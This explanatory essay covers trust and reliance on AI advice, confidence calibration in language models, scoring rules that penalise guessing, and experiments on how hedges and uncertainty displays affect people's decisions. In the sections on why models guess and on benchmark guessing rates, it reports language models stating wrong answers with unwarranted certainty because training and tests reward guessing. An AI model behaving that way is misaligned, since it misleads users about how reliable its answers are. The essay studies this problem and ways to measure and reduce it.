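# Whether openness about an AI system's limitations reduces trust, and how control should pass between system and human

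## What do trust and reliance mean, and is more trust the goal?

An AI system that gives advice can also show users its error rate, its confidence in a particular answer, and the kinds of cases it handles badly. Whether this openness about its limits lowers people's trust, and whether a loss of trust would matter, depends partly on evidence and partly on what "trust" means. In ordinary speech, the word covers both what people think of a system and what they do with its output. This distinction also matters for deciding when a person should overrule a system and when a system should pass a case to a person.

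A physician who has examined a patient and has a diagnosis in mind may then see an AI assistant suggest a different one. She can change her mind or keep her answer, and either choice may be a mistake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, put physicians in roughly this position. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 participants had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented patient cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. Some received sound suggestions, while others received suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors. Physicians who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Their trust in ChatGPT is separate from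 these scores, and researchers measure it in a different way.

### An attitude and a behaviour

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed several decades of research and defined trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which can mean following, changing or ignoring the system's output. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become actions only if circumstances allow. A plant operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it. People can also rely on advice from someone they distrust. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank's adviser but decides that the advice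 is still the best option available.

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" on a seven-point scale. Researchers can observe reliance directly by recording participants' choices.

Measures of trust and reliance are only loosely related. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who rated the AI as more trustworthy also tended to follow it more, with a correlation of 0.425. Their ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how far they agreed with its advice. Even this relationship is uncertain, because the correlation turned negative when the researchers looked separately at the groups that had seen different kinds of explanation. In an interview study, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained of AI's invented facts,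 shallow reasoning and weak mathematics but still relied on it heavily. The researchers attribute this to social factors, in that an AI system is easier to approach than a human expert. Interviews cannot show how common the pattern is.

A more tightly controlled experiment with language models found something similar. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss four reasoning questions with an assistant that argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. On a fifth question, which participants had already answered correctly and with confidence, both assistants argued for the wrong answer. Participants who never learned which answers were correct rated the always-wrong assistant as more deceptive, yet it persuaded them 48% of the time, against 38% for the assistant with a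 perfect record, a difference that chance could explain. Among participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 21% and the previously accurate one persuaded 67%. Feedback protected people from the bad assistant, but it also left most of those with the good assistant open to being misled the one time it was wrong.

### Errors in both directions

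In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it, often because of false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

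Researchers now apply the same idea to single decisions made with AI advice. Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both. These terms describe outcomes, which can result from two psychological tendencies. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it errs less than people do. A radiologist who checks a wrong suggestion carefully and still accepts it has over-relied, but not because of automation bias.

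Over-reliance can be a large problem even among specialists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested scores on the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. No real AI produced the suggestions, and the researchers chose the error rate, so the study shows how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI product.

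More trust would have made these radiologists perform worse, but it might help in other settings, where people reject good advice. Lee and See therefore advised designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

### Two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues object to measuring appropriate reliance by counting how often people end up agreeing with correct advice and disagreeing with wrong advice, because that count mixes influence with coincidence. If the physician and the AI reach the same diagnosis independently, her final answer matches the AI's, but the AI did not influence it. The researchers therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. They calculate two ratios using only the cases in which either the first answer or the advice is correct, but not both.

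Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's advice, out of those where their first answer was wrong and the advice was correct. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps their first answer, out of those where it was right and the advice was wrong. Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who could perfectly tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each.

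Their own experiment shows why the ratios are useful. Two hundred people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of the 16 reviews the researchers had selected. One group also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI's verdict. Relative AI reliance was 30% without highlighting and 39% with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while relative self-reliance barely changed (72% and 69%). The average trust score was 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, so from a questionnaire alone, the highlighting would have seemed to have no effect. People also relied too little on the AI. Even with highlighting, they rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them.

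Improving one ratio often worsens the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations made people more willing to switch to correct advice than explanations that pointed to features of the case. But they also made people worse at keeping a correct answer when the advice was wrong.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) criticize this method in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* because many real decisions include no independent human answer before the AI's appears, and because people who have committed to a first answer may cling to it. Researchers also haven't settled on one measure. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach and ten used the simpler count. The participants in 20 of the 22 were novices, often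 crowd workers with no stake in the task.

### A worked example

Suppose a physician and an AI each read 100 X-rays and judge whether each one shows a fracture. Both are right in 56 cases, only the AI in 24, only the physician in 14, and neither in 6. Alone, the physician would score 70 and the AI 80. Where the two agree, she keeps the shared answer, so only the 38 cases where they differ can change her score. With no warning, she accepts 20 of the AI's 24 good corrections and resists 4 of its 14 bad ones, so she scores 56 + 20 + 4 = 80.

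Now add one of two warnings, both of which lower her score on a trust questionnaire by the same amount. The numbers are invented.

| | No warning | Selective warning | Blanket warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good corrections accepted (of 24) | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Bad corrections resisted (of 14) | 4 | 11 | 8 |
| Relative AI reliance | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 29% | 79% | 57% |
| Final answers that match the AI's | 92 | 81 | 80 |
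| Correct final answers | 80 | 83 | 76 |

Both warnings reduced trust, and they reduced reliance by almost the same amount, but only the selective warning improved the physician's decisions. The blanket warning led her to reject 40% of the AI corrections she had been accepting, both good (8 of 20) and bad (4 of 10). Because she had been accepting twice as many good corrections as bad, a uniform cut was bound to remove more good ones. The same cut would have helped if most of the corrections she accepted had been bad. The selective warning led her to reject 4 of the good corrections and 7 of the bad ones.

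How often a person follows an AI is a poor guide to whether they follow it in the right cases, even when that rate equals the AI's accuracy. Under the blanket warning, the physician's answer matches the AI's in 80 cases out of 100 and the AI is right in 80, but these are not the same 80 cases. In a smaller example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person follows it in exactly 7. The person's final accuracy can be 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%, depending on which 7 they follow.

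Schemmer and colleagues also propose a strict test for a whole task, in which reliance is appropriate only if the person with the AI does better than either would alone. The physician passes with the selective warning, scoring 83 against the AI's 80. With no warning she only ties with the AI, and with the blanket warning she does worse than the AI, though better than she would alone. In the hotel-review experiment, neither group passed. Such a test treats all errors as equal, but they seldom are in medicine, where a missed cancer and a needless follow-up scan have very different consequences.

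### When more trust would be right

There is a reasonable case for simply raising trust. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and its errors follow no pattern the person could detect, Schemmer and colleagues agree that the person should follow it every time. Any override would be more likely to introduce an error than to correct one. The case gets stronger as systems improve. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when an AI is right 90% of the time, a person who follows less than 80% of its recommendations is certain to end up less accurate than the AI alone, however well they choose what to override.

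However, the argument assumes that people can't detect the AI's errors. If the AI fails in recognisable ways, a person who knows them can outperform it. Raising trust in good and bad answers alike loses that advantage, and may also serve interests other than the user's. Schemmer and colleagues note that a financial adviser paid by bonus wants clients to accept advice, and has no reason to help them tell good advice from bad.

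### What a system can disclose

Developers can have a system disclose five things: that an AI produced the advice, how often the system is right overall, how confident it is in a given answer, a known weakness or bias, and that it declines to answer. These disclosures differ in how much they help a person tell good advice from bad.

An "AI-generated" label and a notice that the system is right in 80% of cases are the same on every X-ray, so neither gives the physician a reason to doubt one verdict more than another. The accuracy figure does let her compare the system with herself. People may recognize an AI without the label. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, 94% of those who had chatted with a language model correctly judged it to be an AI, although the researchers had called it only "an advisor".

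A confidence figure changes from case to case. If the system shows 95% for one X-ray and 55% for the next, the physician knows to check the second more closely, provided the figures match how often the system is right (a property called calibration).

She can handle a known weakness with something like a rule. If she is told that the system often misses hairline fractures in children's wrists, she can check those images herself and trust the system as much as before on the rest. Lee and See use "specificity" for trust in particular functions or at particular moments instead of in the whole system, and the older automation studies they reviewed suggest that people can trust selectively in this way. In those studies, people kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand, and a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one.

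When the AI declines to answer, the physician is left with her own first judgement. In the worked example without a warning, her score would rise from 80 to 90 if the AI declined in the 14 cases where only she was right. It would fall to 60 if the AI instead declined in the 24 cases where only the AI was right.

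## Can an AI system tell how likely it is to be wrong?

An AI that declines to answer helps the physician only if it declines in the right cases. To do that, or to attach an accurate confidence figure to each answer, a system needs some signal that separates its likely errors from its likely successes. Current AI systems produce such signals, but the signals are imperfect and often don't appear in the text a user reads.

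### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one, usually with some randomness. The simplest confidence estimate uses these probabilities. If a model gives 80% to the token "B" on a multiple-choice question, its confidence in B is 80%. For a longer answer, developers can multiply the token probabilities, so three tokens at 90% each give about 73%.

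The probability a model assigns to its answer is a poor guide to whether the answer is right when it can be worded in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer, but the model divides its probability among them, so each looks less certain than the answer is. A high probability also means only that the words are likely to come next, so a popular misconception can have a high probability. The model's developers can see these probabilities, but outsiders often can't.

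A user can ask a chatbot how confident it is in an answer, from 0 to 100%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which such ratings helped predict whether models' answers were true, as did the activity inside the network. But the model generates the rating as text, and it need not match the probabilities behind the original answer.

A third approach is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. If 17 out of 20 answers name the same city, the confidence is 85%. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes 20 times as much computation, and for longer answers the system also needs a way to judge whether differently worded replies mean the same thing. Even three tries can be informative. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for Kalai's birthday three times,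 telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The disagreement between these definite-looking dates showed that the model was guessing.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't expose an error that it makes every time. When the same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials.

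Conformal prediction is a statistical method that returns a set of answers instead of one answer with a confidence figure. Suppose a system assigns probabilities to a list of possible diagnoses, and a hospital wants sets that contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time. The hospital takes 99 past cases that have known diagnoses and were not in the system's training data. For each case, it computes a "surprise" score, which is 1 minus the probability the system gave the correct diagnosis. It sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and finds the 90th, which might be 0.85. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis with a surprise score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%.

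If the new case is the same kind as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the correct diagnosis is in the set. This guarantee holds even if the system's probabilities are very inaccurate, but inaccurate probabilities make the sets larger, and a set of ten diagnoses may be too long to be useful.

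The guarantee fails if the new cases differ from the old ones, for instance because the hospital has bought a new scanner. It also holds only on average over all patients. If one patient in seven is a child, the sets could contain the right diagnosis for 95% of adults and only 60% of children and still reach 90% overall. And the method needs a list of candidate answers, which an open-ended question to a chatbot doesn't come with.

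### Checking the figures

Kalai and colleagues illustrate calibration with a weather forecaster. A weak requirement is that the average forecast matches the share of rainy days. A stricter one is that it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other figure.

Calibration error is the average gap between a system's stated confidence and its actual success rate, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. Suppose a system gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 answers at 60% confidence, of which 30 are right. The first gap is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 and the second is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0. Each group holds half of the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. Real systems give many different confidence levels, so researchers group them into bands, and the result depends somewhat on the bands they choose.

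The error of 0.05 here comes entirely from the most confident answers, which a user is probably least inclined to check. Figures with a calibration error of zero can also be useless. The same system is right 70 times out of 100, so it would achieve zero error by stating 70% every time, but that figure would be no more use to the physician than a notice of overall accuracy. The imperfect figures separate answers that are right 80% of the time from answers that are right 60% of the time. Developers who notice the gap can relabel "90%" as "80%", but relabelling cannot separate answers that all carry the same figure.

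Pretraining, the first stage of training, tends to produce well-calibrated probabilities. The model learns to predict a huge body of text, and it incurs a larger penalty the less probability it gave to the words that actually came next. If it systematically gave too much probability to some class of statements, lowering that probability would reduce the penalty, so training pushes the model to do so. Later stages reward the model for answers that people or automatic graders score highly, and the pressure toward calibration can disappear. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4, a model from 2023, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage.

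### Why models guess

A model with well-calibrated probabilities can still write false statements. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it may correctly give each date a probability of about 1 in 365. But when it has to answer, it picks one date, and the reader sees only "3 July", not the probability.

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to the simpler task of classifying statements as valid or invalid. Any language model can be used for this task by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. On a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, they prove that a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least about twice its misclassification rate, minus two corrections. One correction is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, and the other is small when the model is well calibrated.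 The factor of two appears in the case of birthdays, where a model that can't distinguish true ones from false ones misclassifies about half of the test statements, while nearly all the birthdays it produces are wrong.

For facts that follow no pattern, the lower bound on a model's error rate depends on the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate the share not yet seen at all. If many facts appear only once in the training text, many more are probably missing from it.

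None of this makes false answers inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never invent a fact if it used only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be of little use for most questions. That still leaves the question of why models that can write "I don't know" so often write something else.

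The researchers argue that developers tune models to do well on tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Letting a model search the web doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing can still raise the score when the search finds no definite answer.

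People's reactions to wording may add to the pressure on models to sound certain. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a paper on language models' reluctance to express uncertainty, measured how often people relied on answers with different opening words. They relied on 4% of answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those beginning "I am certain it's". Results differed even between phrases that mean nearly the same thing, with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". Almost all the percentages are multiples of four, so each probably rests on about 25 judgements, and some of the smaller differences may be chance. Still, opening an answer with doubt greatly reduces how often people rely on it. If developers train a model on people's ratings and the raters prefer assured answers, the model will learn to sound assured whether or not it is right.

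### A rule for when to answer

Kalai and colleagues propose changing how tests are scored. The model would be instructed to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

This penalty makes the threshold the exact point at which answering starts to pay. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

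p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering beats "I don't know" when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The −pt terms cancel, leaving p > t.

With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so one wrong answer cancels three right ones. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) If a model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should decline. At 75%, the expected score is 0 whether it answers or declines.

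Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40. One guesses on those 40 and the other declines to answer them. On an ordinary test, the guesser scores 70 and the other model scores 60. With t = 0.75, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so the guesser's 30 wrong answers lose it 90 points and its score falls to −20, while the other model still scores 60.

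Some exams for people have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the confidence threshold in the instructions and adding the penalty to the main tests that developers already compete on. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model does best when the penalty is heavy, and a bold one does best when it is light. If the threshold is stated, the same model can do well at every level by adjusting how readily it answers. Researchers can check whether a model does this by asking the questions at several thresholds and comparing its error rates.

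The rule helps only if the model's confidence is accurate. In the calibration example, answers given with 90% confidence were right 80% of the time. With a threshold of 0.85, the system would give all 50 of those answers and lose an average of a third of a point on each. The right threshold also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. This matters when a hospital or agency uses confidence figures to decide which cases go to a person.

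### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a factual test that penalises guessing. When it launched the test, the firm argued that a model should never make up facts, although an attempt that may fail can be useful in other work, such as programming (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The current version has 3,000 questions with open answers.

The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which it describes as a model's tendency to guess when it does not know the answer. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. The rate is therefore not the share of all answers that are wrong. Results from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, show the difference. The models are now old, and the last three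 columns follow from the two figures the paper reports for each model.

| Per 100 questions, November 2025 | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 | 81% | 49 | 12 | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64% | 39 | 22 | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26% | 22 | 62 | 42% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest rate and gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5. It declined many questions because it had much less knowledge, and the answers it did give were right slightly less often than GPT-5's. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate means little without the accuracy.

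Some of the strongest models still guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports guessing rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. GPT-6.2 Astra also ranks second among all models in accuracy on the test, so a model can have broad knowledge and still guess often.

Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less accurate. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that guessing fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The November figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is higher than GPT-6 Astra's, although the firm may have used different versions of the test. Developers now have some reason to care about the result, because Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes it in the firm's overall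 ranking of models. Accuracy on the test counts for 10% of the ranking and avoiding guesses for 5%, which is a modest version of the change that Kalai and colleagues wanted.

### What a single accuracy figure hides

If a system can't reliably estimate how likely each answer is to be right, its developer can at least publish how often it is right overall. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) show how much that overall figure can leave out. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

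The five best of 18 models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants in a family. Part of this drop is expected by chance, because a system that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, will get four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. Weaker models fell much further. The least consistent of the 12 models plotted met this standard in just 18.6% of families, although all 12 could solve at least 98.5% of families on some attempt.

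These percentages don't apply to easy questions in general, because the test draws only on questions that at least one of five leading models had already answered incorrectly. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text. A user who knows this can double-check a model's answers about pictures.

### Training a model to state its confidence

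Developers can also train a model directly on the confidence it states. One suitable penalty is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is 70%, stating 90% gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Stating 50% also gives 0.25, while stating 70% gives 0.21, the lowest possible value, so overstating and understating confidence both increase the penalty. Kalai and colleagues cite *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Damani and colleagues, as an example of work on training models to reason about their uncertainty. This kind of penalty needs questions whose answers can be checked, so it is easier to apply to arithmetic than to career advice.

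## Do people trust an answer less when the system says it is unsure?

Even when a model states its confidence accurately, its developer still has to find out how people react. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested one of the simplest forms of disclosure, a phrase of doubt at the start of an answer. They gave 404 US crowd workers eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people can't answer, even with a quick web search. Participants could consult any source they liked.

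One group of 114 people had no AI. The other 290 saw answers with linked sources, presented as coming from a fictional search assistant. The researchers had taken the answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong. Of these 290 people, one group saw no hedges, a second saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me that...") on half of the answers, and a third saw impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but it seems like...") on half. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

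| | No hedges | "I'm not sure" | "It's not clear" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matches the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
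| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI by about 6 percentage points. People who answered without the AI matched its answer 58% of the time, so its advice without hedges added about 22 points of agreement, and the hedges removed roughly a quarter of that. The hedges also lowered people's confidence in the AI's answers. On the two questionnaire measures of trust, people's beliefs about the system's ability, honesty and goodwill hardly changed, but their willingness to use it fell.

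Accuracy rose by 9 points even though the hedges were placed at random, because agreement with the AI fell only on its wrong answers. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so if agreement had fallen equally on right and wrong answers, accuracy would not have changed. Agreement probably fell only on the wrong answers because hedges prompted people to check. In the first-person group, participants said they had done their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Even so, people who never saw the AI did much better on the questions it got wrong.

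### First-person and impersonal doubt

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have a stronger effect than impersonal ones, but their evidence for this is weak. Impersonal hedges had no statistically significant effect compared with no hedges, but they didn't differ significantly from first-person hedges in agreement, confidence or accuracy either. The two wordings clearly differed only in people's willingness to use the system.

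The result reverses when hedged answers are compared with unhedged ones within each group. Impersonal hedges lowered agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, while first-person hedges lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that chance could explain. "It's not clear" may make people doubt that particular answer, while "I'm not sure" may make them warier of the whole system. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group, which was almost the same as for people who saw no hedges at all.

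Participants' explanations fit this reading. When asked why the system expressed doubt, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. A few participants suggested that the system was avoiding liability or trying to appear thoughtful.

### When a hedge is worth its cost

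A hedge on a right answer can lead someone to reject it. With the impersonal wording, people's accuracy on questions the AI got right fell from 94.8% without a hedge to 83.1% with one, a loss of 11.7 points. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 48.0%, a gain of 15.2 points. If w is the share of hedged answers that are wrong, hedging helps overall when

w × 15.2 > (1 − w) × 11.7,

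which gives w > 11.7/26.9, or about 43%. For first-person hedges the loss was smaller, and the same calculation gives a threshold between a quarter and a third.

Half of the hedged answers in this experiment were wrong, so both wordings improved people's accuracy overall. If an assistant were wrong only once in 20 answers and hedged at random, its hedges would make people less accurate. With the impersonal wording, accuracy on the hedged answers would fall by about 10 points (0.95 × 11.7 − 0.05 × 15.2). This estimate is rough because the figures behind it have wide margins of error and people would probably react differently to a system they knew to be accurate. But as models improve, hedges need to be better targeted at wrong answers to be useful.

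### What people infer from the text

When an answer comes without a hedge or a confidence figure, people have to judge it by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well they do this. Across several experiments, 301 people in the US each read a language model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities, but did not show it to participants.

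In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, and the participants' confidence was higher for it 59% or 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The models' confidence was therefore a fairly useful signal of their errors, but little of that signal came through in their explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, people also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, their estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

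The researchers then had the models write explanations of different lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The median GPT-3.5 explanation was 115 words in the long version and 34 in the short one. A third version gave only the answer and the expression of confidence, in about nine words. People's confidence closely followed the wording but also rose with length. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On the same pairwise measure, they scored 54% with the long version and 57% with the third.

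Hedges have had very different effects in different experiments, and differences in design may help explain why. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people almost never relied on answers that began with "I'm not sure", whereas Kim and colleagues' participants still agreed with about three quarters of the hedged answers. The first experiment used a simulated trivia task without real model answers. In the second, a fluent explanation with citations followed each hedge, which probably offset some of the doubt. Some participants' answers also matched the system's by coincidence.

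Steyvers and colleagues also simulated a system whose wording matched the model's confidence. Different participants had seen the same question answered in different styles, so the researchers kept only the responses where the wording happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" for an answer in which the model had little confidence. In those cases, participants estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

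Hedging did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A hedge could alert them to a doubtful answer, but they had no better answer of their own. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, which may be why hedging improved their answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Confidence scores made people more likely to accept the AI's high-confidence recommendations, but their decisions did not improve, because they also did poorly on the cases where the AI did poorly.

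### Words, percentages and colours

Hedging phrases are easy to read, but how much people rely on an answer doesn't always match the confidence the phrase expresses. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants relied on 84% of answers that began "It's most likely" and 16% of those that began "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess". They relied on 68% of answers that began "I'm fairly sure it's", the same share as for "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence.

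These averages can hide disagreement between readers. Suppose a system writes "likely" when its answers are right 75% of the time. A reader who takes the word to mean 60% will reject too many answers, and one who takes it to mean 90% will check too few. Neither has reason to suspect a misunderstanding. The UN's climate panel deals with this by defining its terms, using "likely" for a probability of at least 66%.

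Language models may not use words for uncertainty as people do. *“very likely” Means “uncertain”?*, a 2026 conference paper, compares models' use of such words with a collection of human expressions of uncertainty and describes how the two differ. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), the doubt that models express in words also varies greatly with the subject and the course of the conversation.

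A percentage avoids the ambiguity of words, but Kim and colleagues note that even experts often misread numerical uncertainty. Microsoft's guidance for designers suggests phrases such as "I am 60% confident that..." and "I'm not sure, but it seems...", and warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire. Users seem to like explicit labels. Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) describe earlier workshops in which participants asked for percentages, or for high, medium and low ratings, with colours to mark doubtful passages.

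However, what people ask for may not help them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of showing uncertainty on 192 people, using medical questions like those of Kim and colleagues. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. Another saw a diagram with a number for each step of the argument. A third saw red shading behind individual words, darker where the model was less certain. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information.

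Shading the words increased people's agreement with the AI. The bar and the diagram did not, but they made people less confident in their own final answers. People who saw the diagram also checked less through web searches and links, whereas the spoken-style hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment led to more searching. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

It is unclear why the shading increased agreement. Perhaps a page with only a few red words looks reassuring, or people take the detail as a sign of care. The model's uncertainty about a word can also be more about phrasing than fact. The researchers calculated the uncertainty figures differently for each display format, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the figures. *U-Lens* (2026) raises another problem with long answers. Even if the system marks the uncertain passages, users still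 have to work out which of them matter for the task and what to do about them.

### How an AI's confidence affects people's confidence in themselves

Seeing an AI's confidence can also change how people judge their own ability. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 more alone, giving their confidence as a percentage each time. In the middle round they answered first and then saw the AI's prediction and confidence. The AI, a conventional statistical model, was right 80% of the time and had an average confidence of 80.4%.

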